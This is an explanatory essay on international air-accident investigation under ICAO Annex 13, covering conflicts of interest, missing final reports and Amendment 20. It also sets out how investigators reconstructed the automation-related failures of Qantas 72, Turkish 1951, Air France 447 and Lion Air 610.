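Annex 13's main remedy for conflicts of interest is delegation, and the best-known example is Malaysia Airlines flight 17. A missile destroyed the Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, about two-thirds of them Dutch. Ukraine had several such conflicts. It was fighting a war in the area, its own forces had missiles of the same family, and it had left the upper airspace open to airliners. Within a week it delegated the investigation to the Netherlands.

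Under Attachment F to Annex 13, the state responsible for an investigation decides whether to delegate it. If it delegates the whole investigation, the two sides should sign a formal agreement, and the new investigating state writes and issues the final report. If it delegates only a part, such as the examination of an engine, it usually keeps responsibility for the whole. Delegation does not release a state from its obligations, so Ukraine still had to use every means to help. Under clause 5.13, the delegate also needs the original state's consent to reopen a closed investigation.

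The Dutch Safety Board concluded in October 2015 that the warhead of a Buk surface-to-air missile had brought down Flight MH17. It also found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace as a precaution. A Ukrainian authority probably could not have judged its own government on this point in wartime with the same credibility.

Delegating the investigation to the Netherlands did not remove every practical problem or conflict of interest. The crash site was in a war zone, and the Dutch team could not start recovering the wreckage until November 2014. The Netherlands had its own interest as the home of most of the victims, and Dutch prosecutors were leading the criminal investigation while the safety investigation was under way. Russia had an accredited representative in the safety investigation but rejected its conclusions. Still, the participating states received a detailed public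 report within fifteen months, and it criticized the state that had delegated the work.

### What others can do if a state stalls

If the state where an accident occurred neither investigates nor delegates the investigation, other states can ask to take over under clause 5.1.3, a Recommended Practice. The state is presumed to consent if it does not reply within thirty days, but it can block the request by refusing. A takeover gives the new investigators no right of access to the site or the wreckage, so they may have to work from satellite data, maintenance records and information from the manufacturer.

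The clause also provides no remedy when a state opens an investigation and never finishes it. China Eastern flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800, dived into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China, the country's regulator, led the investigation and issued brief statements on the first two anniversaries, but neither statement gave a cause. According to press reports in 2025, it refused a request for the findings, saying their release could endanger national security and social stability.

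China was still withholding the final report when ICAO approved its latest amendment in March 2026, according to *ICAO Rewrites the Crash Investigation Rulebook*, a blog post by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets. The report was then three years past its twelve-month target of March 2023. The post calls it four years overdue because it counts from the crash itself.

The United States took part as the State of Design and Manufacture, and China sent the recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. However, clauses 5.14.2 and 5.26 forbid a participating state to reveal the recorder data or the findings without the investigating state's consent. These clauses protect an honest investigation from leaks, but they also let the investigating state keep the data and findings secret when an investigation stalls.

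Under clause 6.6.1, if neither a final report nor an interim statement appears within a reasonable time, a participating state may ask to release its own statement on the safety issues. Thirty days without a reply again counts as consent. This too is a Recommended Practice, and a refusal can block the release. The statement also covers only safety issues, which is much less than a full account of the accident.

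### India and flight AI171

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. In its preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) said that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the cut-off position just after take-off. It also reported that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The AAIB did not identify which pilot was speaking or explain why the switches had moved.

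India had three of the five state roles, as the State of Occurrence, Registry and Operator, and the United States had the other two. The NTSB took part with advisers from Boeing and from GE Aerospace, which made the engines. According to press reports in June 2025, ICAO took the unusual step of offering one of its own investigators without being asked. India first declined, then admitted the specialist as an observer.

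These arrangements have not ended the distrust. The AAIB belongs to the civil aviation ministry, which also oversees the regulator. *AI 171 Crash* (Zore, 2026) quotes an interviewee who said many people felt the AAIB was under pressure "not to go against Boeing or GE" because a finding against either company would lead to American job losses. A motive is not evidence of interference, and the same suspicion would arise after almost any crash of an American aircraft.

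India missed the twelve-month target. *AI-171 Crash* (Gajara) attributes the delay to the involvement of several countries and to unfinished work on the engines and the flight data. It also reports that a pilots' body opposed the release of interim findings because they might cause confusion. On the first anniversary of the crash, the AAIB said it would publish the final report only after completing the investigation and the international consultation (IANS, 2026, *Ahmedabad Plane Crash*).

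By then India's Supreme Court was also hearing petitions for an independent inquiry under its supervision. It decided to wait for the AAIB's findings before considering another inquiry. At the start of September 2026, the civil aviation minister said that the investigation was in its final stage, according to Prokerala's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026). The government had promised to give the court the final draft in a sealed cover in the first week of October, and the court had set the next hearing for 13 October. The government had also told the judges about four simulation tests connected with one petitioner's application. The petitioners have no role under Annex 13, so they went to a national court to seek some of the influence that the manufacturer and the airline have under the rules.

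### How many reports are missing

Stalled investigations are not rare. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) has produced several counts of final reports.

| Accidents in | Number of accidents | What IATA counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 214 | Investigations that conformed with the Chicago Convention | 45% |
| 2018–2023 | 269 | Accidents with a final report | 57% |
| 2019–2023 | 203 | Completed investigations | 63% |

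IATA (2023) made the earliest count and found only 31 reports that had appeared within a year. The second count is in an ICAO Assembly working paper, and the latest is in IATA's safety report for 2025.

Part of the rise in IATA's share probably comes from the method. When IATA published its first count in June 2023, some of the accidents were less than a year old. By the latest count, all were more than two years old, so investigators had had longer to finish. The descriptions of what counts as a success also differ. Some of the rise may still reflect progress, since FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports* describes a similar trend in ICAO's own figures.

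The regional differences are larger than the change over time. IATA (2026) gives a completion rate of 19% for Africa and 60% for Latin America and the Caribbean. The rate was 67% or 68% in the Middle East and North Africa, North Asia and Asia-Pacific, 75% in Europe, 78% in North America and 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. A high rate doesn't prove that investigations are independent, since a state can finish a report on time and still leave out findings that embarrass it.

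Africa's figure suggests that a lack of money and expertise is a large part of the problem, because African governments are unlikely to have that many more reasons for secrecy than others. In *Silence as Risk*, the aviation lawyers Stovold, Wilson and Bond (2026) list limited resources among the causes but describe parallel criminal or judicial proceedings as the most common source of delay. They also name national security, conflicts of interest, divided responsibility and political embarrassment. They give no figures for how often each occurs.

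Airlines, pilots, air traffic controllers and aircraft manufacturers complained about missing reports in a joint statement that IFALPA published. The manufacturers' support suggests that they don't always prefer silence, but a trade association's general position is weak evidence of how a company behaves when its own aircraft has crashed.

### Amendment 20

ICAO's Council adopted Amendment 20 on 27 March 2026, and most of it will apply from 23 November 2028. The provisions on conflicts of interest are only guidance, so ICAO went too far when it announced that the new standards "will ensure" that such conflicts do not halt or compromise investigations.

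The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the draft that went to ICAO's Council, part by part:

- **Conflicts of interest:** A new Attachment G encourages a state with a possible link to an unlawful act against an aircraft to delegate the investigation voluntarily or to invite ICAO as an observer. Attachments are guidance.
- **Duty to finish:** A new Note clarifies that a state must complete its investigation and publish a final report even if somebody attacked the aircraft. Some states had ended safety investigations early in such cases. Notes are also guidance.
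- **Access to evidence:** Clause 5.4.3 currently guarantees investigators access to all "available" evidence without delay. The amendment deletes "available". The clause is a Standard, so this change binds states.
- **Reporting to ICAO:** States will no longer have to send ICAO a preliminary report, but they will have to send final reports for aircraft above 2,250 kg, instead of 5,700 kg as now.

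When ICAO announced the adopted text, it confirmed the change on evidence and likewise described the conflict-of-interest measures as guidance. It added that a state may invite ICAO and other countries as observers, and should communicate with victims' families. An observer can report that investigators never received a radar recording, but cannot make anyone hand it over.

Stovold and colleagues view the amendment more favourably. They acknowledge that it contains no sanctions, but they think it leaves states less room to excuse delay, and that delegation now looks like a normal way to protect an investigation's credibility. IATA also welcomed the clearer freedom to delegate and invite observers. This freedom may well help a government that wants to be believed or lacks the staff for a large investigation. However, Ukraine was able to delegate the MH17 investigation without the amendment,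 and Iran could still have kept the PS752 investigation under the new text.

The one-word change to clause 5.4.3 may have more effect. A defence ministry can currently argue that a classified radar recording is not "available". The European Commission warned that the word could be misread in this way when investigators ask for sensitive data. From November 2028, the text will no longer support that argument. A state that still wants to withhold such evidence will have to notify ICAO of a difference, so other governments will at least know in advance.

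## How investigators reconstruct a failure of automation

Even with full access to the wreckage and the recorders, investigators may struggle to explain an accident in which a computer was partly in control. A broken turbine blade shows where it fractured, but software leaves no physical trace. Three kinds of failure recur:

- A component supplies false data. A sensor or computer sends out a wrong value, and other systems act on it.
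- The software does what its designers specified, but the specification is wrong. Nothing breaks, so tests on the recovered computer find no fault.
- The crew and the automation misread each other. The pilots don't know what the system is doing, or the system responds to a situation that the aircraft isn't in.

Most serious accidents involve more than one of these. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, false data from one sensor activated MCAS because its specification let it act on a single sensor's data. Investigators need to separate the three because each has a different remedy, such as a new part, a corrected specification or better training.

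### The evidence and the methods

The cockpit voice recorder picks up alarms and clicks as well as speech, and investigators can match these sounds to the flight data recorder's measurements. Both recorders leave gaps. The data recorder, for example, samples each measurement at a fixed rate, so it can miss events shorter than the interval between samples. It may also show that a control surface moved but not which computer commanded the movement, or what a sensor measured but not what appeared on the pilot's screen.

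Investigators also download the fault messages stored in the aircraft's computers and test the components that survive. Laboratories expose a suspect unit to heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference to see whether the fault returns. They often try the harsher tests on an identical unit first, to avoid destroying evidence. These tests are good at finding broken parts, but they can easily miss an intermittent fault that clears when the unit powers down.

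*In-flight upset* (2011), a final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes two standard methods engineers use to search for causes. Fault tree analysis starts with an event, such as an uncommanded dive, and reasons backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis starts with one component, lists the ways it can fail, and reasons forwards to the consequences. Manufacturers do these analyses before an aircraft enters service. After an accident, investigators check the documents to see whether anybody foresaw the failure.

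A fault tree can also include probabilities. Suppose a dive requires two independent units to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. The chance of a dive in a given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in ten billion. If either failure alone is enough, the chance is roughly the sum of the two, or one in 50,000. The calculation is wrong if a single cause can disable both units, and it leaves out any combination of failures that nobody thought of.

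Simulation lets investigators test a theory against the recorded data. They can feed the recorded inputs into an engineering model of the aircraft, or put pilots in a flight simulator and see how they respond. A close match shows that the proposed sequence could have caused the accident, but another sequence might match equally well. Flight control software normally gives the same output when it is rerun with the same inputs and timing, but an AI model may not.

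Finally, the design and certification files show what the manufacturer promised the regulator. The European guidance that applied to the Airbus A330 required failures with worse effects to be rarer. A "catastrophic" failure, which could destroy the aircraft or kill people, had to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure a few of those on board, could occur no more than once in ten million flight hours. These figures did not apply directly to software errors. According to US guidance from 1988, it was not feasible to count the errors left in a program after testing.

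### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when it suddenly pitched nose-down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, twelve of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

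Australia led the investigation as the State of Occurrence, Registry and Operator, and France took part as the State of Design and Manufacture. The United States had none of these five roles, but its investigators helped because the American company Northrop Grumman had made the unit that failed.

The aircraft had three of these units, which convert sensor readings into values such as airspeed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the flight control computers push the nose down to prevent a stall. Two minutes before the first dive, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes, and labelling many of them as valid. The data recorder captured 42 spikes in angle of attack, including one immediately before each dive. Most showed 50.625° when the true figure was about 2°.

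The recorder did not store the flight control computers' commands, however, and it sampled the angle of attack once a second although the unit transmitted it sixteen times a second. The ATSB therefore had to infer how the spikes had caused the dives. Airbus, whose expertise was the main contribution from the designer's side, ran a series of simulations:

1. It fed the recorded movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, into a model of the aircraft. They fully explained the first dive, which ruled out turbulence.
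2. It fed in the pilots' recorded control inputs. These could not explain the elevator movements.
3. It fed in pairs of false spikes and varied how long the second one lasted, until the model's elevator movements matched the recorded ones.

Investigators found a flaw in how the software handled spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2. If either reading differed sharply from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid. If a second spike was present at that moment, the average became (50.6° + 2.3°) ÷ 2, or about 26°, and the computers acted to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. Two protective functions moved the elevators by 4° and 6°, which added up to the 10° shown on the recorder. The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes.

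The computers were working as specified. Airbus had added the 1.2-second rule in the early 1990s to correct a different problem it had found on a test flight. In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen a dive that the crew could not counteract. But it identified only one way this could happen, with two units sending false data at once, and put the probability below one in a billion flight hours. Northrop Grumman had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure in its own analysis of the unit.

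The dives on flight 72 were the only known case in 28 million flight hours of the A330 and its sister type, the A340. That is about 3.6 cases per hundred million hours, which is within the limit for a hazardous failure but about 36 times Airbus's own target. One event can't establish a rate. Still, the calculation was falsely reassuring because it covered only double failures, and this was a single failure.

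The ATSB never determined what triggered the spikes. From the pattern of false values, it concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. The unit had stored no fault messages from the flight, and extensive tests could not reproduce the problem. The ATSB judged that the trigger was unlikely to be a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration or electromagnetic interference, including from a naval transmitter near Learmonth. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere could have struck a chip, but there was too little evidence to confirm or exclude this.

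Eight days after the accident, without waiting for investigators to explain the fault, Airbus told crews to switch off any unit that showed the warning signs. The fault appeared on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008. The crew switched off the air data part of the unit within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second rule and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings keep jumping. It also reviewed how the A320 and A380 handled such data. Northrop Grumman improved the unit's ability to detect its own faults.

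France's investigation agency, the BEA, had one objection appended to the report. It wanted the gap in Northrop Grumman's failure analysis classed as a safety issue. The ATSB refused because it had no evidence that the company's method was at fault. The BEA may have had a good technical case, but a stronger finding against an American supplier would also have taken some attention away from a French-built aircraft.

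### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Netherlands led the investigation as the State of Occurrence. Turkey was the State of Registry and of the Operator, and the United States was the State of Design and Manufacture.

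The problem began with one of the aircraft's two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal's reflection from the ground. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, normally used the left altimeter and switched to the right only if the left reported a fault. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet during the approach without registering an error.

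The autothrottle has a "retard flare" mode that cuts thrust to idle just before touchdown. The mode requires a height reading below 27 feet and flaps extended beyond a set position, among other conditions. The false height and the landing configuration met all the conditions while the aircraft was still at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot was using the correct height from the right altimeter, and it kept raising the nose to stay on the descent path as the aircraft slowed. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) also traces the stall to this divergence between the autothrottle and the autopilot.

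The crew had clues, because the captain's screen showed −8 feet and both pilots' screens showed "RETARD". But their manuals did not explain what a faulty left altimeter would do to the autothrottle. Air traffic control had also turned the aircraft towards the runway late, so it had to descend onto the glide path from above. Idle thrust looked normal because the aircraft needed to slow down and descend anyway.

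The speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. The crew were still working through the landing checklist, although the airline's rules required them to abandon the approach if they had not finished by 1,000 feet. A stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back. By the time the crew applied full thrust, nine seconds after the warning, the aircraft had stalled and was too low to recover.

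The data recorder had captured the false height and the change of mode. The investigators inferred from software tests that the altimeter had marked at least some of its negative heights as normal. They could not establish why the altimeter produced negative heights. Its manufacturer suggested that the signal had passed from the transmitting part to the receiving part without reaching the ground, perhaps because of ice or snow combined with corrosion. But the original computers and receiving antenna worked properly when the investigators tested them with new cables.

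Boeing's safety history was probably the most revealing contribution from the American side. In 2004, Boeing's safety review board considered two flights on which the autothrottle had entered the same mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warning to intervene. Boeing received few reports that contradicted this conclusion. Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned the fault. The fault had also occurred twice shortly before the accident flight, and neither crew reported it.

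Boeing already had a partial solution, software installed on new aircraft from 2006 that compared the two altimeters' readings and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, had another company's autothrottle and could not use the software. The investigators also found that the comparison did not always work. While the older autothrottle had behaved as designed, the newer one acted on heights that the altimeter had marked as unusable, which its designers had not intended.

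Boeing warned all 737 operators a week after the crash. It later developed a comparison function for the older autothrottles, and the FAA required airlines to install it. The Dutch Safety Board had also asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning, since the visual cues had failed to alert three pilots.

### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447, an A330, crashed in mid-Atlantic, and search teams did not recover its recorders from almost four kilometres down until May 2011. For nearly two years before that, BEA investigators had only floating debris, some bodies and 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite. They could tell from the messages that the airspeed readings disagreed, but not what the pilots had done.

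France led the investigation because the crash happened over the high seas and the aircraft was registered in France. France was also the State of the Operator, Design and Manufacture, so the designer's state both ran the investigation and supplied most of the technical knowledge. Brazil, the United States, Britain, Germany and Senegal appointed representatives.

The recorders showed that the autopilot disconnected while the captain was resting outside the cockpit. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that inconsistent airspeed readings caused the disconnection, "likely following" the blockage of the pitot probes by ice crystals. Pitot probes are forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure to determine speed. The flight controls also switched to a backup set of rules, called alternate law, which lacks the normal protection against stalling.

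The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The probes had begun working again within about a minute. The aircraft fell for more than three minutes with its nose up, and the pilots never made the sustained nose-down input needed to recover.

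The design of the stall warning may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the stall was at its deepest. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again, so the action seemed to make things worse.

The BEA inferred the blockage from the weather, the brief loss of valid speeds, and earlier incidents with the same type of probe, since any ice would have melted long before anybody could examine the probes. The recorder did not store the speeds shown on the right-hand screen, in front of the co-pilot who was flying. It also did not record the exact position of the flight director, a pair of guidance bars on each pilot's screen. The BEA calculated that the bars had probably indicated nose-up inputs at several points.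 The co-pilot may have followed them, but nobody can confirm it.

The BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) also could not determine what the pilots believed was happening. They may have thought that the stall warning was a false alarm, or that they were flying too fast. The voice recorder captured what they said, but people under stress rarely explain their reasoning aloud.

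After the 2009 change of probes, regulators required new designs to cope with ice crystals. Airbus changed its software to stop the autopilot from re-engaging when the speed data were unreliable. The BEA also asked the European regulator to review how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds. The difficult search led to an increase in the required life of the recorders' underwater beacons, from 30 days to 90.

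### Fixing a cause without fully explaining it

All three investigations led to design changes even though part of the explanation was missing. The probes were replaced while flight 447's recorders were still on the seabed. Northrop Grumman could not say what had made its unit send out spikes, but Airbus could still stop the flight control computers from acting on them. Engineers who understand how a fault leads to harm can often prevent the harm without knowing what caused the fault, because they can break the sequence at a later step.

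Such a fix protects against only the sequence the engineers know about. An unexplained fault remains in service and could disrupt another system that uses the same data. Airbus's review after flight 72 found weaknesses in how the A330 handled other measurements, although none was significant. Replacing the probes made a repeat of the first step in the flight 447 accident less likely, but could not help a crew that lost reliable airspeed for another reason.

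It is also hard to prove that a fix for a rare event has worked. The flaw behind the Qantas dives had been in service for sixteen years before it hurt anybody, so several years without another injury would have been likely even without new software. Engineers can get better evidence by testing the new software with the same spikes.

### The criticism of "pilot error" findings

Critics of accident reports argue that findings about the crew can hide faults in the design. One reason is that recorders capture a pilot's last actions to the second, while an engineer's decision may have left only a few old documents. The ATSB could not determine exactly why Airbus's reviews had missed the flaw, partly because so little information remained nearly twenty years later. An investigation can therefore describe the crew's mistakes in much more detail than the designers', even if nobody intends to be unfair.

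Interested parties may also influence what the report emphasises. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the Dutch Safety Board had removed or softened criticism of Boeing in the flight 1951 report after objections from an American team that included Boeing and federal safety officials. The Board had commissioned a study of the crew's performance from Sidney Dekker, who put much more weight than the report did on the aircraft's design and on what Boeing had not told pilots. The Board published the study only after the article appeared. It replied that amending a draft in response to comments was normal practice. This is true under Annex 13, but it does not show that the changes were justified.

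A similar dispute broke out in France in 2011. The main French pilots' union suspended its participation in the flight 447 investigation after learning that the BEA had dropped a recommendation on the stall warning from an interim report. The BEA said the subject needed more work, and it included a recommendation on it in the final report a year later.

The published reports still contain a good deal about design. Four of the Dutch Safety Board's eleven recommendations were addressed to Boeing, and its account of the 2004 review is damaging to the company. The BEA also examined the flight director and the stall warning at length. Yet *The Final Chapter*, *Flying* magazine's account of the flight 447 report, described almost all the contributing events as matters of crew training and expectations. Readers who see only the headline findings can easily miss the material on design. The French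 appeal court that convicted Airbus and Air France in 2026 took a very different view of who was responsible.

Defenders of the crew findings also have a reasonable case. The BEA studied in detail thirteen earlier flights on which A330s or A340s had lost reliable airspeed, and every crew had kept control. According to the Dutch Safety Board, flight 1951 could have continued normally if its crew had correctly carried out the stall recovery procedure as soon as the warning began. Leaving out such facts would hide problems in training. Under Annex 13's definition, an action and a design feature can both be contributing factors, so investigators do not have to choose between them.

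But manufacturers can also become overconfident when earlier crews handle a fault successfully. Boeing relied on pilots to notice when the autothrottle cut thrust too early, and the three pilots on flight 1951 noticed too late. If a safety assessment assumes that the crew will catch a fault and they don't, that is also evidence against the assessment. The criticism is therefore strongest when a report recommends more training without testing the assumption about pilots.

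Designers' mistakes deserve the same kind of study as pilots' mistakes. The ATSB found that researchers had published very little on how design engineers and safety analysts evaluate complex systems, or on how better tools, training and guidance could help them avoid errors.

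## Lion Air 610 and the 737 MAX's flight control software

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 less than three months old, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about eleven minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. As on Qantas flight 72, false angle-of-attack data led flight control software to push the nose down, but this time it did so more than twenty times. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's investigation authority. It was published on 25 October, four days before the twelve-month target, which most investigations miss.

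### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it worked

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, in reshaped casings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, design-stage tests showed that these engines tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Pilots should have to pull harder as they raise the nose towards a stall, and the new engines weakened that resistance. Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, an extension of an existing system that adjusted the stabiliser automatically.

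The stabiliser is the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by tilting the stabiliser until the aircraft holds its attitude without any force on the control column. MCAS moved it as follows:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps, the wing panels used for take-off and landing, fully retracted.
2. One of the two flight control computers compared the angle of attack with a threshold that depended on speed. It used only the sensor on its own side of the aircraft. The computers took turns, one flight each.
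3. Above the threshold, the computer tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, by up to 2.5° at low speed and 0.65° at high speed. A full movement took about ten seconds.
4. When the angle of attack fell again, the computer moved the stabiliser back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

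If a sensor was stuck at a high value, the last step could repeat for the rest of the flight. Boeing had assumed pilots would use the switches to trim the aircraft fully back to neutral each time, so the movements would not accumulate.

Pulling back on the column, a pilot's natural reaction, did not stop MCAS. On a 737, pulling back normally cuts off automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had to disable this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. Pilots could disconnect the stabiliser's motor with two switches beside the thrust levers, but they then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

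### How a bad sensor got onto the aircraft

The trouble began with the aircraft's previous left angle-of-attack sensor. From 26 October, the captain's speed and altitude readings disappeared on several flights, and engineers repeatedly reset the system and cleared the fault messages. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor. This was the right decision, because later tests showed that the old sensor had a broken circuit that worked only above about 60°C.

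The replacement sensor, second-hand from another airline's 737, read about 21° too high. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired it in 2017. American investigators watched an Xtra technician work on a similar unit and found a likely explanation. If a switch on one test instrument was in the wrong position, the technician could introduce an error without noticing, and the sensor would still pass every check before leaving the workshop. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate on the day KNKT published its findings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

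The installation test in Denpasar should have caught the error. When the NTSB and Boeing ran the same test on another MAX, with a sensor deliberately misaligned by about 33°, the fault was obvious. The Denpasar engineer did not record the readings. He gave KNKT photographs as evidence of the work, but one showed a time before the new sensor had arrived, and others were of a different aircraft.

### The flight that survived

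The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening as flight 043. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at lift-off and ran for the rest of the flight, about 96 minutes. The captain gave control to the first officer, then compared the two pilots' displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own display was wrong.

After the flaps retracted, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty Lion Air pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser, a fault whose procedure pilots memorise, and used the switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When he reconnected it a few minutes later, the nose-down movement returned almost at once. He disconnected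 it again, and the crew trimmed by hand.

They then continued to Jakarta because none of their three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT called this decision highly unusual. In the maintenance log, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on. He left out the stick shaker and the disconnected motor. An engineer in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 02:30.

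The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention automatic trim "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 08:30, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

### The flight of 29 October

Flight 610 took off at 06:20 with a new crew, and the stick shaker again started at lift-off. The first officer asked the captain whether he wanted to return to the airport, but got no answer. Two minutes later the flaps were fully retracted, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain trimmed the nose back up and called for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from acting. The pilots had no reason to connect the flaps with the nose-down movement, because their manuals did not describe MCAS. The flaps were retracted again at 06:25, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

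KNKT's timeline shows 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes, and the captain countered every one. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist. He first told the captain there wasn't one, then found it and read it aloud between calls from air traffic control.

At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. In KNKT's excerpts from the voice recorder, he did not mention that he had been trimming against the aircraft every few seconds. MCAS activated five more times in the last minute, for about 24 seconds in total. The first officer trimmed back for only about ten seconds and tried to hold the nose up with the column. The recorded force on the column rose from 65 to 93 pounds (about 42 kg), while certification rules allow at most 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull. The first officer said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The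 captain, who was speaking to air traffic control about altitude, answered that it was OK. By 06:31:46 the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

### Who did the investigating

Indonesia led the investigation as the State of Occurrence, Registry and Operator, and the United States took part as the State of Design and Manufacture. Australia and Singapore assisted, Malaysia provided information, and all three appointed accredited representatives. KNKT read out the flight data recorder in its laboratory, with Australian, Singaporean and American representatives and Boeing taking part.

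Most of the evidence about the design was in the United States. The NTSB organised the sensor tests and brought in the FAA, Boeing and the sensor's manufacturer. In December 2018, representatives of KNKT, the NTSB, the FAA, Boeing, Lion Air and Indonesia's aviation regulator recreated both flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. After two full MCAS movements with no trimming back, one participant described the control column as "too heavy". In about forty pages of KNKT's appendices, the NTSB's certification specialist analysed how Boeing and the FAA had approved MCAS.

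KNKT could hardly have examined the certification without help from Boeing and the FAA, the manufacturer and regulator whose work was in question. It could check the forces on the control column in a simulator, but it depended largely on Boeing's records and explanations for what the company's test pilots had done in 2012 and 2016. The findings were still very critical of Boeing, which suggests that the arrangement worked reasonably well in this case.

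Indonesia's regulator also had a chance to question MCAS. In April 2017, it sent a team to Boeing to validate the MAX's American certificate. Boeing briefed the team on MCAS, but none of the nine extra requirements Indonesia raised were about the system.

### The "Major" rating and the three-second assumption

Before certifying a system, a manufacturer has to classify how bad each possible failure would be. The Major class, one below Hazardous and two below Catastrophic, covers failures that significantly reduce safety margins or significantly increase the crew's workload. The classification determines how rare the failure must be and how closely engineers have to study it.

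Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as Major, based on simulator sessions in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6°. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5°. Its pilots tried the larger movement in the simulator and rated it as only Minor at low speed. The overall rating remained Major because of the high-speed tests from 2012, which Boeing judged still valid.

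Boeing based these ratings on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement easily, trim against it at once and follow the runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. Following FAA guidance, it also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). The flight recorder shows the stabiliser moving at about 0.25° per second, so a three-second response would have limited the movement to about 0.75°. On flight 610, the crew first trimmed nose-up about eleven seconds after MCAS first started, when the stabiliser had already moved 2.3°.

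A slow first response was only part of the problem. The captain answered each later activation within about seven seconds but made no progress, because MCAS kept starting again. Even with a third pilot to help, the crew of flight 043 did not disconnect the motor until more than two minutes after they reported an instrument failure to air traffic control.

The simulator sessions had also made the fault look easier to recognise than it was. The NTSB found that Boeing had moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. Its test pilots therefore did not have to cope with the vibrating column and conflicting speed and altitude readings that a faulty sensor would cause at the same time. KNKT concluded that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and inconsistent with a Major rating.

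The rating also meant that Boeing did not have to examine the failure with a fault tree or a failure mode and effects analysis, which were compulsory only for Hazardous and Catastrophic failures. AirInsight considers this one of the most relevant of KNKT's 89 conclusions. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to the manufacturer's own staff. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says an international panel of regulators found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly. The panel also found that Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf had faced "undue pressures".

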